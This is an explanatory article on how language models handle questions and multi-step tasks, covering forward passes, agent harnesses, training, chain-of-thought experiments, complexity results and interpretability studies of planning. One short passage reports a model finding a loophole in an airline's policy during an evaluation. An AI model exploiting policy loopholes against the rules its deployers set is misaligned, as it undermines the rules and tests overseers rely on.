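# Do large language models answer questions or solve multi-step problems? The evidence from reasoning and tool use

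## What a language model does when it is given a question or a task

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its core is a neural network, which consists of layers of adjustable numbers called parameters, often many billions of them. Developers set these numbers by training the network on a very large body of writing. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. At first people mostly asked these systems questions. Now people also give them tasks that take hundreds of steps, such as finding a fault in a large program. Observers disagree about whether to describe a system doing such a task as still returning a response to an input, solving a problem in steps, or even pursuing a goal.

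People disagree about whether language models answer questions or solve multi-step problems partly because they describe different parts of how a model works. A model reads and writes text in tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. Millière and Buckner's *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT-4's software splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". GPT-3 treated "940" as one token but "941" as two, "9" and "41", which partly explains why models can make mistakes in arithmetic with long numbers.

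### One request, handled three ways

Suppose someone asks how many days passed between the launch of Sputnik 1 (4 October 1957) and the first crewed Moon landing (20 July 1969). The answer is 4,307.

A model can give a single-shot answer, in which it writes only a number, with no working, tools or second attempt. Any recall of the dates and any counting must therefore happen inside the network. The number may be right or a plausible near miss, and the reader can't tell which from the reply.

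The model can also write a chain of thought before answering, which is intermediate reasoning that it can use as input for what it writes next. In this example, it would write the two dates, then the eleven full years to 4 October 1968 (4,018 days, counting three leap days), then the 289 remaining days, then the sum. This is a multi-step problem in the sense that later steps depend on the results of earlier ones, so a missed leap day would make the total wrong. Writing out the steps improves accuracy on many problems of this type.

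The model can also work as part of an agent, which consists of the model and the software around it, called a harness. The model chooses each action from the results of earlier ones until it stops. The harness offers it a search engine and a way to run code. The model writes a tool call, which is text that triggers an action by other software, and the harness runs the search and returns the results. If some pages give 5 October for Sputnik's launch, the local date at the launch site, a sensible next action is another search to settle the date. The model then writes a short program to subtract one date from the other, reads the output and replies.

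All three replies could be identical, character for character.

### From one token to a whole reply

The basic step in all three cases is the forward pass, one run of the input through all the network's layers. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) sets out the stages. The network turns each token into a list of numbers and adds information about its position. These lists then go through a stack of blocks (12 in the smallest GPT-2). In each block, a mechanism called attention lets each position draw on relevant earlier positions, so that "it" can pick up information from the noun it refers to. A further small network then processes each position separately. Finally, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard function converts the scores into probabilities.

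One forward pass yields one token. To get a reply, the software has to loop, and Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, breaks the process into five operations: tokenise the input, run the forward pass, select a token, append it to the history, and render the result as readable text. The last four repeat. If $z_1, \dots, z_t$ are the tokens so far and $F_\theta$ is the network with its parameters $\theta$, then

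$$\ell_t = F_\theta(z_1, \dots, z_t), \qquad z_{t+1} = \sigma(\ell_t)$$

where $\ell_t$ is the set of scores and $\sigma$ is the rule for selecting a token. The simplest rule takes the highest score. Other rules draw at random according to the probabilities, which is one reason the same question can get different answers on different days. The new token joins the history and the pass runs again, until the model produces an end marker or reaches a limit. Within a pass the network can handle all positions in parallel, but the passes have to follow one another.

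On this view, a chain of thought needs no extra mechanism. The model adds the tokens for "three leap days" to the history like any others, and every later pass takes them as input. Boman cautions that later computation may not use them, and that the written reasoning may be wrong or may misdescribe what led to the answer.

Once the reply is complete, the model keeps nothing from the exchange, and its parameters are unchanged. Van Duijn and colleagues describe it as a memory-less function, $f(p) \rightarrow a$, from a prompt $p$ to an answer $a$. A chatbot appears to remember the start of a conversation because the software sends the earlier exchanges again with each new message.

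### The loop that a harness adds

Van Duijn and colleagues describe an agentic LLM as an LLM plus a harness. One example is Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains its harness step by step.

Suppose a user asks for help to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The harness assembles a prompt containing general instructions, a list of available tools, the permissions that apply, the current folder and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model's reply includes a tool call with a command to print the README. The harness runs the command, adds the call and the file's contents to the end of the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model writes a message without a tool call, such as "I added a diagram", and control returns to the user. One of the listed tools only updates a written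 plan, so the plan is also text in the prompt.

Bolin notes that a single turn may involve hundreds of tool calls. These can exhaust the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can handle in one call, so Codex replaces the history with a shorter version once it passes a certain length. Codex's requests are also stateless, so each one includes the history or its replacement. The description $f(p) \rightarrow a$ therefore remains true at step 200 of a long job, but $p$ now contains the results of 199 earlier actions, many of which altered files on a real machine.

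This makes it hard to say how good the model alone is at such work. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing, states that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. It also separates the transcript, the record of everything the agent wrote and did, from the outcome. For example, an agent's claim that it has booked a flight is part of the transcript, while the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation.

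### How training shapes the model

Training comes in stages, and the stages reward different things.

In pretraining, developers start from random parameters and show the network text from the web, books and code, up to trillions of tokens of it. At each position the network gives probabilities for the next token, and an algorithm nudges the parameters so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. Formally, training maximises

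$$L = \sum_i \log P(u_i \mid u_{i-k}, \dots, u_{i-1}; \Theta)$$

the summed log-probability of each token $u_i$ given the $k$ tokens before it, with $\Theta$ for the parameters. The network always gets the true preceding text here, even where its own guess was wrong. In use it has to continue from its own output, mistakes included. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) treats these as two different kinds of next-token prediction that critics tend to run together.

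A pretrained model is good at continuing documents, so it might well respond to a list of exam questions by writing more questions instead of answering them. Developers address this with instruction tuning, in which they continue the training on a smaller set of examples that each pair an instruction with a good response. The objective can still be to predict the next token, with only the data changed. Some developers include stronger models' worked solutions to problems in mathematics, science and coding. Models also learn the format of tool calls at this stage.

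Reinforcement learning changes the objective by making behaviour more likely when its outcome earns a reward. With human feedback, people rank several responses to the same prompt, developers train a second model to predict the rankings, and that model's scores serve as the reward. Where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or coding, developers can do without human raters. The model produces a batch of attempts, the program marks each one right or wrong, and training favours whatever the successful attempts contained. Because the program marks the finished answer, nobody needs to specify which intermediate steps the model should write. Developers use this kind of training for most reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer.

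### What "it only predicts the next token" leaves open

The AI researcher Murray Shanahan defends the deflationary description by saying that "it is an engineering fact that this is what an LLM does" (quoted in Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, 2024). This is correct as an account of the output step, because every forward pass ends in scores for the next token, whatever the task.

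In the single-shot answer of 4,307, the pass may have scored "4" highest because that exact figure appeared in the training text. It may instead have retrieved two dates and computed something close to their difference. Or it may have estimated only the rough size of such numbers, with the rest of the answer correct by chance. The output step is the same in each case, so the phrase "next-token prediction" does not distinguish them.

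Millière and Buckner use the term "Redescription Fallacy" for the mistake of concluding that a system can't have some capacity because its workings can be described in simpler terms. A piano, for example, is a set of hammers striking strings, but it still produces harmony. Ruling out a capacity requires evidence that a system of the simpler kind can't have it.

The same point is a reason for caution about right answers. Millière and Buckner recall a thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block in which a machine holds a conversation by looking up replies that a large team wrote in advance. Its replies are excellent, but most philosophers would not call the process behind them intelligent. Language models memorise parts of their training text, so they may be looking up the answer to any question that appeared in it. Skill at prediction is not evidence of foresight either. Language models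 are better than humans at predicting the next token of web text, but *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* reasonably objects that they might still be poor planners.

Grzankowski and colleagues argue that training a language model to answer questions or give advice makes it a question answerer or an advice giver, as well as a token predictor. At the lowest level of description, they argue, a model only multiplies arrays of numbers. In their view, we can say it predicts tokens because developers optimised those calculations for that purpose, and the same reasoning applies when developers later train it to answer questions or give advice. They compare this to Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its makers started to improve it as a toy. They also argue that calling models token predictors leaves some of their differences unexplained. A model trained on baseball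 and one trained on baking both predict tokens, so that description doesn't account for why the baseball model is bad at explaining how to whisk an egg.

Grzankowski and colleagues also claim that a model learns, in training, a web of associations among tokens that reflects how sentences and paragraphs fit together. In their view, the model maps this web as well as predicting from it. In support, they cite the way attention draws on many earlier tokens at once, and work at Anthropic that identified clusters of concepts inside a model.

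The Play-Doh comparison can't support that claim, because it concerns what a model is for and would hold even for a model that did all its work by lookup. To find out what a network computes, researchers have to change the encoding of the input, alter a value inside a layer, or corrupt a line of the written working, and see whether the answer changes. Boman lists interventions of this sort and warns against reading too much into diagrams of the architecture. A design with no explicit loop may still carry out a computation equivalent to a loop.

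### Steps, choices and goals

People who argue about whether language models "really" solve problems tend to treat three questions as one: whether the model takes intermediate steps, whether it chooses those steps itself, and whether it pursues a goal, meaning that it uses its abilities to bring about some outcome.

A pocket calculator multiplies two long numbers in many intermediate steps, all of which an engineer fixed in advance. Systems that contain a language model can also follow fixed steps. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows, in which code determines the steps, from agents, in which the model directs its own process. In one of its workflow examples, a model writes an outline, checks it against set criteria, and then writes the document. Each step may involve skilled writing, but a programmer chose the steps.

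The Decoder's *Frontier Radar #1* describes a demonstration in which OpenAI's o3 model was given an image to analyse. The model searched the web for context, wrote code to zoom in, searched again and then answered, without a person having laid out those steps.

However, a system that chooses its own steps may not be pursuing a goal. A program that browses the web by picking each link based on the previous page is constantly making choices, but it may have no aim. A coding agent might choose forty actions and then stop without fixing a bug it could have fixed. By contrast, a thermostat has a goal in a minimal sense, since it keeps a room near a set temperature, but it has no plan and almost nothing to choose between.

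It can also be unclear which goal a system's behaviour serves. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy during a test that involved booking a flight. The test marked this as a failure, but Anthropic judged the result better for the customer than the expected solution. A reader would need the transcript as well as the score to see that the model might have served the customer's goal well.

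On one view, a language model only returns responses to prompts. Each call is self-contained, and the model appears to persist across calls because a harness keeps sending it a longer prompt. Saying that the model solves a problem or wants something then describes how its output looks to a reader.

On the opposing view, a description should cover the whole system over the whole task. The system divides up a request, picks tools, takes in the results and adjusts its approach, so The Decoder calls the agent an "executing problem solver". Every step consists of next-token predictions, but on this view that matters no more than the fact that a person's every step consists of neurons firing.

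## Arithmetic and parity: what writing out the steps adds

In the Sputnik example, a model could write 4,307 straight away or work through the years and leap days first. If the written steps played no part in reaching the answer, both methods would get about the same number of problems right. School arithmetic is a convenient test because each problem has one correct answer and people can count the steps it needs.

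### Eight solved problems in the prompt

The usual test is GSM8K, a set of school word problems published in 2021 by Cobbe and colleagues, who describe each problem as taking two to eight steps. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave several models these problems with two prompts, each beginning with eight solved problems. The answer-only prompt gave just the result of each solved problem. The worked prompt put a few sentences of reasoning before each result, for example that someone has five tennis balls, two cans of three make six more, and five plus six is eleven. They didn't retrain the models, so the parameters were identical under both prompts.

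GPT-3 solved 15.6% of the problems with the answer-only prompt and 46.9% with the worked prompt. The version tested was text-davinci-002, which Wei and colleagues presumed to have 175 billion parameters. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, went from 17.9% to 56.9%, and OpenAI's programming model Codex went from 19.7% to 63.1%.

The gain depended heavily on how many steps a problem had. Another collection, MAWPS, separates one-step problems from longer ones. On the one-step problems, GPT-3 scored 90.9% without writing out its working and 88.8% with it. On the multi-step problems, writing out the working raised its score from 33.8% to 91.7%, about the same as on the one-step problems.

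Small models did not benefit from worked examples in the prompt. On GSM8K, accuracy fell from 4.0% to 2.4% for a version of GPT-3 with an estimated 6.7 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues found that small models wrote fluent but illogical steps, which led to worse answers than when they answered directly.

Wei and colleagues also tested which part of the working mattered, using Google's LaMDA model. It scored 6.5% on GSM8K with the answer-only prompt and 14.3% with the worked one. When prompted to write a row of dots about as long as the required equation before answering, it scored 6.4%, so extra tokens alone didn't help. When it gave the answer before the reasoning, it scored 6.1%, so the worked examples probably didn't help just by helping the model recall relevant knowledge. Other experiments are needed to tell whether the answer in a particular reply depends on the reasoning written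 before it. When the model wrote only an equation as its working, it scored 5.4%. Much of the difficulty in these problems seems to be turning the story into an equation.

The wording of the examples also affected the results. In one task, the score was 99.6% with one person's worked examples and 71.4% with another's. Two of the researchers failed to write examples that got the model to reverse a list of five items, but a third wrote a set that let it solve the task perfectly.

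In 2021, Nye and colleagues were already having models write intermediate results into a "scratchpad". Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, reports that this raised their models' scores on evaluating polynomials from 8.8% to 20.1%. Kurtulush also cites an experiment by Cobbe and colleagues, in which a 6-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K fell from 20.6% to 5.2% after they trained it to give only the final answer. Later in 2022, Kojima and colleagues showed that solved examples weren't essential. Adding "Let's think step by step" to a question was often enough to make a large model write out its working and to improve its answers.

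### Why one pass can run out of steps

Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model that anyone can download, has 28 layers. Each layer works on the output of the layer below, so a single forward pass can perform at most 28 layers' worth of operations in sequence. Each layer does a lot of arithmetic, but in parallel. The model uses the same 28 layers for hard and easy questions, and a longer question adds parallel work but no layers.

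Writing a token gets around this limit, because the next pass starts from a finished result and can use all 28 layers for the following step. After 100 tokens of working, the longest possible chain of dependent operations is roughly 100 times as long.

This also suggests a reason why the dots failed. Each dot triggered another pass, but the dots were the same whatever the problem was, so they carried no result back to the first layer. (LaMDA also had no training in using dots, so the experiment doesn't show that no network could benefit from them.)

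A small problem called parity shows what storing a result does. Given a string of 0s and 1s, the task is to say whether the number of 1s is odd or even. Take 1, 0, 1, 1. Before reading anything, write "even", since there are no 1s yet. The first digit is a 1, so write "odd". The 0 changes nothing, so write "odd" again. The next 1 turns it to "even", and the last 1 turns it back to "odd", which is the answer. In symbols, with 0 for even and 1 for odd,

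$$s_0 = 0, \qquad s_i = (s_{i-1} + x_i) \bmod 2$$

where $x_i$ is the $i$-th digit and $s_i$ is the word written after reading it. Each step needs only the last word and the next digit, and the steps don't get harder as the string gets longer.

Parity is also hard to guess. Changing any one digit reverses the answer, so on a random string of 100 digits, a model that uses only 99 of them does no better than chance.

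Wei and colleagues tested a version of this with a coin that starts heads up. Some people flip it, others don't, and the model has to say whether it is still heads up. With two people, LaMDA scored 49.0%, about chance, when it answered without writing out its steps. When it wrote them out before answering, it scored 99.6%. It stayed near chance when it wrote dots instead of steps (50.7%) or gave its reasoning after the answer (50.2%).

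Without writing out the steps, PaLM could answer the coin-flip question for two people, but it failed with three or four, which was more than the examples in the prompt had. A network with dozens of layers is deep enough to track three coin flips, so the failure must have come from what PaLM had learned to do in one pass, which was much less than a network of its depth could do in principle.

Parity doesn't require step-by-step work. A network could combine the digits in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. Four digits take two rounds. If each layer did one round, 28 layers would cover $2^{28}$ digits, about 268 million. Fixed depth is therefore a limit, but a network using this method would reach that limit only on extremely long inputs.

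### What the theorems say

The formal results concern transformers, the design with stacked attention blocks that nearly all current language models use. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys these results. Researchers in this field hold the number of layers constant and let the input grow without limit. They often let a few other quantities grow with it, such as the number of bits the network uses for each number.

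The main limit, proved by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), is that a transformer that answers in one pass can only solve problems in a class called $\mathsf{TC}^0$. A problem belongs to this class if circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve it at every input length, using a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with that length. The gates compute "and", "or", "not" and "majority", which outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. Less formally, enough processors working in parallel could solve these problems in constant time. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* suggests that the design that lets transformers run well on parallel hardware also causes this limit, and that any network built for training at massive scale will probably have a similar one.

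Parity is in $\mathsf{TC}^0$. A circuit can test in parallel whether the string has at least one 1, at least two, and so on, then use the results to determine whether the total is odd. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a single-pass answer to parity, however long the string is. Some recent papers get this wrong. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, lists parity among the problems that a constant-depth transformer can't solve, and Kurtulush writes that transformers can't compute it at any scale. The proof that Kurtulush cites covers an idealised "hard" attention, which uses only the highest-scoring positions. It extends to ordinary attention only under extra assumptions.

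A better example of a problem beyond one pass is tracking the order of five cups through any number of swaps, two cups at a time. There are only 120 possible orders, so a machine with 120 states can do it by updating the order after each swap. Simulating such machines in general is complete for a class called $\mathsf{NC}^1$, meaning it is as hard as any problem in that class, and the cup problem is a standard example of a complete problem. Most researchers believe that $\mathsf{NC}^1$ is larger than $\mathsf{TC}^0$, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve the cup problem in one pass for every number of swaps.

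Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, then worked out how much written steps add. Let $n$ be the length of the input and $t(n)$ the number of tokens the model writes before its answer. Their main result includes

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathsf{TIME}}\left(t(n)^2 + n^2\right)$$

$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n))$ is the set of problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about $t(n)$ steps. $\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))$ is the set that some transformer can solve with $t(n)$ written tokens. The tilde means that logarithmic factors are ignored. The left-hand side means that a transformer can imitate the machine by writing one token per step. The right-hand side means that it can't do far better than that.

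How much writing out the steps helps depends on the number of tokens written. If that number grows in proportion to the length of the input, the model can track the cups. If it grows with the square of the length, the model can work out whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets, a problem that is also beyond a single pass under standard conjectures. With any polynomial number of tokens, the model can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time. But Merrill and Sabharwal couldn't identify any problem on which a logarithmic number of tokens, around ten for an input of a thousand, would help.

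This last point matters for single-shot answers, which usually take a few tokens and therefore more than one forward pass. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) cites a proof that a model writing a logarithmic number of tokens is still inside $\mathsf{TC}^0$, so writing "4,307" in three tokens doesn't escape the limit.

These results depend on assumptions. The original limit assumed that the precision of each number grows only with the logarithm of the input length. *Transformers in Uniform TC$^0$* (2024) proves the same limit for precision far beyond anything practical, which removes most of this concern. Merrill and Sabharwal's proof that written steps help needs a more artificial network, in which attention falls equally on some positions and ignores all others, and a standard normalisation step is slightly altered. The proof also shows only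 that suitable parameters exist, and training may not find them. Its tokens record the moves of a Turing machine, which are very different from the sentences a model writes when solving a word problem.

The theory rules out very little that a user would notice in a single-shot answer. If the standard conjectures hold, then for certain problems no single fixed network can always be right at every length. A network could still be right most of the time, and at any particular length a deeper network or a table of stored answers might supply the correct answer. The theory doesn't predict that a model will fail on an eight-step school problem, and if one does, the network's depth is unlikely to be the cause.

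Jiao, Lai and colleagues (2026) explain the gains on school problems differently in *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models*. They argue that worked examples lead a model to break a problem into smaller tasks that it already mastered in pretraining, and they object that accounts based on depth neglect the model's uncertainty about which task it faces. For GSM8K, the two explanations don't seem to me entirely opposed, because a network that has learned only short operations needs both the right breakdown and somewhere to store the results.

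A network can also get extra depth without producing tokens, by repeatedly feeding its internal values back into itself. Xu and Sato analyse such designs. If a calculation has many independent parts, a looped network can do all of them in one loop, while a chain of thought has to write them out one by one. But a model writing a chain of thought can make random choices between tokens, which Xu and Sato prove useful for estimating certain quantities that are too hard to count exactly.

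### Capping the length of the answer

Kurtulush tested three models on five benchmarks, once with room to write out steps and once with a tight limit on the reply. The models were Qwen-2.5 with 7 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1 with 8 billion, none of which has a hidden reasoning phase. Replies with written steps could run to 2,048 tokens. In the capped version, Kurtulush told the models to answer directly and cut them off after 32 tokens on most benchmarks, 64 on MATH (competition mathematics) and 256 on HumanEval (short programs). MMLU and ARC-Challenge are multiple-choice tests, mostly of knowledge and school science.

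| Benchmark | Cap (tokens) | Qwen 7B, capped → steps | Llama 8B, capped → steps | Qwen 32B, capped → steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 32 | 23.1% → 91.1% | 13.8% → 73.6% | 39.9% → 93.8% |
| MATH | 64 | 16.8% → 84.3% | 4.7% → 63.3% | 31.9% → 87.3% |
| MMLU | 32 | 74.1% → 78.7% | 68.8% → 71.3% | 82.0% → 84.4% |
| ARC-Challenge | 32 | 90.5% → 90.5% | 82.2% → 85.5% | 94.5% → 95.2% |
| HumanEval | 256 | 74.4% → 45.7% | 51.8% → 61.0% | 62.2% → 85.4% |

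The multiple-choice scores barely move under the cap, and the mathematics scores collapse. The collapse is also worse for longer problems. On GSM8K problems with two or three calculations, the larger Qwen model still got 53.8% right under the cap. With four to six calculations it got 18.0%, while with written steps it stayed above 90% on both groups. (Kurtulush reports a similar pattern for HumanEval, but the capped scores in that breakdown average about 16%, against an overall score of 62.2% in the same paper, so it's safer to ignore them.)

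Models might have memorised GSM8K answers, so Kurtulush repeated the test on GSM-Symbolic, which keeps the structure of the problems and changes the names and numbers. The gap between capped and written-out answers was still 59.8 to 65.4 percentage points, which makes memorisation an unlikely explanation for it. Kurtulush concludes that the pattern comes from the architecture, but a model that had never learned to do several calculations in one pass would give the same result.

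The cap also only roughly approximates a single pass, as Kurtulush acknowledges. Generating 32 tokens takes 32 passes, and that is enough room to write "16 − 7 = 9, 9 × 2 = 18". The two conditions differ both in total computation and in whether the model can store results, and the experiment can't separate these effects. Some capped replies may also have started writing out the steps and reached the limit before giving an answer. Kurtulush responds that 32 tokens were plenty for MMLU and ARC, but models may be more inclined to start explaining on arithmetic questions.

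The study's theoretical motivation is weaker than its data. The study sorts the benchmarks into complexity classes, which describe how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size and don't strictly apply to a fixed set of school questions. It also started from a theorem about the depth of transformers which, by Kurtulush's own calculation, would apply to these models only for prompts longer than $10^{10^{34}}$ tokens. The actual prompts had a few hundred to a few thousand tokens.

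### Where written steps add little or do harm

Forcing models to write steps did not lower their scores on MMLU and ARC, although Kurtulush had predicted it would. But scores of up to 95% under the cap left little room for change in either direction, and the models may have seen some of the questions in training. The one clear loss was on HumanEval, where the smaller Qwen model dropped 28.7 points when it explained its approach before writing the program, a result Kurtulush does not explain.

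Other studies find that the benefit is mostly confined to mathematics and symbolic problems. A review by Sprague and colleagues, cited by Pan and colleagues and by Kurtulush, covers more than 100 papers and includes tests on 20 datasets. On MMLU, it traced 95% of the gain to items with an equals sign in the question or the reply. Wei and colleagues had earlier found that written reasoning lowered GPT-3's score on one test of common sense from 79.5% to 73.5%.

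Pan and colleagues also describe work by Liu and colleagues on psychological tasks where people do worse if they deliberate. Models also did substantially worse on such tasks when they used a chain of thought. In planning problems about stacking blocks, Stechly and colleagues found that worked examples helped only when they closely resembled the test problem, and that the gains faded as problems became more complex than the examples. This result is a reason not to assume that a model shown written steps can apply them as a general method to problems of any length.

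### From prompting to training

In 2022, users had to prompt a model to show its working, but developers train reasoning models to do it. OpenAI announced o1, the first well-known reasoning model, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and described its training in much more detail.

DeepSeek's most informative experiment was training a preliminary model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning without first showing it worked solutions. The rewards depended on whether the final answer was correct and whether the reply followed a simple format, not on whether the model checked its work. During training the replies grew longer, and in more of them the model went back over a step or tried another approach. The replies were also hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, which is unsurprising because the model wasn't rewarded for readability.

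The Sputnik problem shows how a reward for the final answer can encourage checking. Suppose one attempt misses a leap day and ends with 4,306. Another makes the same slip, then recounts the leap years, finds 1960, 1964 and 1968, and ends with 4,307. Only the second attempt earns the reward. The reward also reinforces the slip in that attempt to some extent, but slips appear in failed attempts too, whereas recounts are more common in successful ones.

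Checking is especially useful to a language model because it can't erase what it has written. To recover from a wrong total, the model has to write that the total is wrong and continue from a corrected one. Pretraining gives it relatively few examples of this, since most published solutions leave out the author's false starts.

Critics object that reinforcement learning only brings out an ability that the pretrained model already had. The early prompting results partly support them, since eight worked examples tripled GPT-3's score without changing a parameter. In 2025, Yue and colleagues tested the objection more directly by giving models many attempts at each problem and counting it as solved if any attempt succeeded. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their pretrained versions on a single attempt, but the pretrained models caught up and often overtook them when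 given enough attempts. This fits how the training works, because a model has no successful attempt to learn from on a problem it never solves.

The evidence is mixed. In 2025, Liu and colleagues at Nvidia reported that after they trained a model for longer and on a wider range of tasks, it solved some problems that the original model had failed on every attempt.

Training can greatly improve a model's results even where the critics are right that it only brings out existing abilities. If a solution has 50 steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently and without correcting mistakes, it solves the whole problem about once in 200 attempts. If training raises the figure for each step to 99%, it succeeds about 60% of the time. The pretrained model could already do every step, and someone with an answer key could find its one correct attempt, but a user with a new problem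 has no key. At 500 steps, the pretrained model's chance of success falls to about one in $10^{23}$, so no practical number of attempts would reveal the ability that training supposedly brought out.

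## Rhymes, two-step facts and probes: what is worked out before anything is written

Models score higher on tests when they write out their steps, but the scores don't show what happens inside the network before it writes. A model with 28 layers could carry out a short chain of steps within one forward pass, and it could also settle on a word ten tokens before writing it. Researchers have to examine the numbers inside the network to find out whether it does either.

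### Reading a hidden state, and changing it

The hidden state is the list of numbers, often several thousand long, that the network has for a token position after a given layer.

Probing is one way to study hidden states. Researchers collect the states from thousands of prompts for which they know some value, such as the answer to a sum. They train a small, separate program called a probe to predict that value from the state, then test it on new prompts. If the value is one of ten digits and the probe is right 95% of the time, the state contains information about the value.

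The other way is intervention, in which researchers alter a hidden state while the model runs and see whether the output changes. They can strengthen or weaken one component of the state, or use activation patching, which replaces the whole state at one position with the state from a different prompt. Unlike a probe, which can only show that information is present, an intervention can show that the output depends on it.

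### Dallas, Texas, Austin

The best-known interventions of this kind are in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku continues with "Austin". A person would get there in two steps, by way of Texas, which neither the prompt nor the answer mentions. The network might have worked out the state on the way or memorised a direct link from Dallas to Austin.

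The units of a language model are hard to interpret because most of them respond to many unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a substitute for part of the network, with 30 million units called features, only a few of which are active at a time. They labelled features by looking at the texts that activated them most. Some responded to Texas, and others became active just before the name of a capital. For a given prompt, they traced how much each active feature raised or lowered the activity of later features and the score of the output token. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to raise the score of "Austin".

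The map describes the substitute, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues intervened on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became less active and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model continued with something that wasn't a capital. They also ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features stood for California. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento".

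A memorised link from Dallas to Austin can't explain that result, because the prompt still named Dallas. But the map did contain that direct link, so the network was using the two-step route and the shortcut at once.

Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, found a similar two-step route in Qwen2.5-7B. Merin prompted the model for the capital of the country where a given city is located. Merin then identified the part of the hidden state that distinguishes countries and replaced it, at the city's name, with the same part from a prompt about a city in another country. In 79% of pairs, the model then named the other country's capital. Replacing a random part of the state had almost no effect.

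Models are much less reliable on two-step questions than the Dallas example might suggest. Pan and colleagues report that Biran and colleagues traced many failures to the network completing the first step too late in its layers. Feeding the late result back into an earlier layer could correct the answer. Pan and colleagues also cover a study in which accuracy fell by nearly a factor of three after researchers removed the questions a model could answer through a direct association.

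Unwritten steps also occur in arithmetic. Haiku correctly completes a line of code that checks the value of (4 + 5) × 3. Lindsey and colleagues found that the features for "4 + 5" pushed the model towards writing "9", but also contributed to a multiplication that used the 9 as an intermediate result. Other features, which responded to the form of the expression, favoured using the 9 in the multiplication over writing it as the answer.

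### A rhyme chosen before its line

Lindsey and colleagues also gave Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote a second line about hunger that was "like a starving rabbit". They found features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active on the newline token, before Haiku wrote the first word of the second line. They had expected it to improvise, choosing a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

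They then suppressed both features and activated one for "green", taken from another poem, at one position after another. Only the intervention at the newline changed the last word. The planned word also affected the words leading up to it. The "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which made "like" more probable. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model instead wrote a transition that suited "habit".

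In a broader test on 25 randomly chosen poems, they injected "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After a line about the moon's gentle light, for instance, it had originally ended on "night", and with the injection it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". (One of the lines they list as a success for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so the feature may stand for the animal more than for the word.)

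The 70% result shows that Haiku can write towards a word researchers choose for it. It is less clear how often Haiku chooses a word in advance by itself, since Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. For the other poems, the substitute network may have lacked the right features, or the model may have improvised. The method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published were successes. It also can't explain why each position draws on particular earlier positions, because it takes those links as given. They call their cases existence proofs, which seems right.

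Researchers have since looked for the same thing in models that anyone can download. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for planning. A hidden representation of a later word must cause the model to write both that word and a context that fits it. (Ameisen also worked on the Anthropic study.) An early representation of "Austin" in "The capital of Texas is Austin" would not count, because "is" would come next whatever the capital was.

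Their simplest test of both conditions is the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". They tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The largest wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, while the two smallest always wrote "a". Features related to accountants were active before the article, and switching them off made "an" less likely. Where a model had failed, multiplying the activity of such features by five often corrected the article, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

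A related test shows that a model may be able to work out an answer without using it to plan its wording. After a sentence in which four of five dogs leave, the models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could calculate that one was left but tended to write "there are 1 dog".

The accountant example requires planning only one word ahead. Hanna and Ameisen also tested models on 985 opening lines of couplets, and the larger models found a rhyme more than half of the time. The models often represented a rhyming word before they reached the end of the second line, but even the larger ones seldom shaped the line to lead up to it.

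*What's the plan?* (2026) proposes a way to measure whether a planned rhyme has shaped a line. Researchers steer the model towards a rhyme, let it write the line, delete the last word, and have the model complete the line again. If the rhyme shaped the earlier words, the model should produce it more often than it would after other lines.

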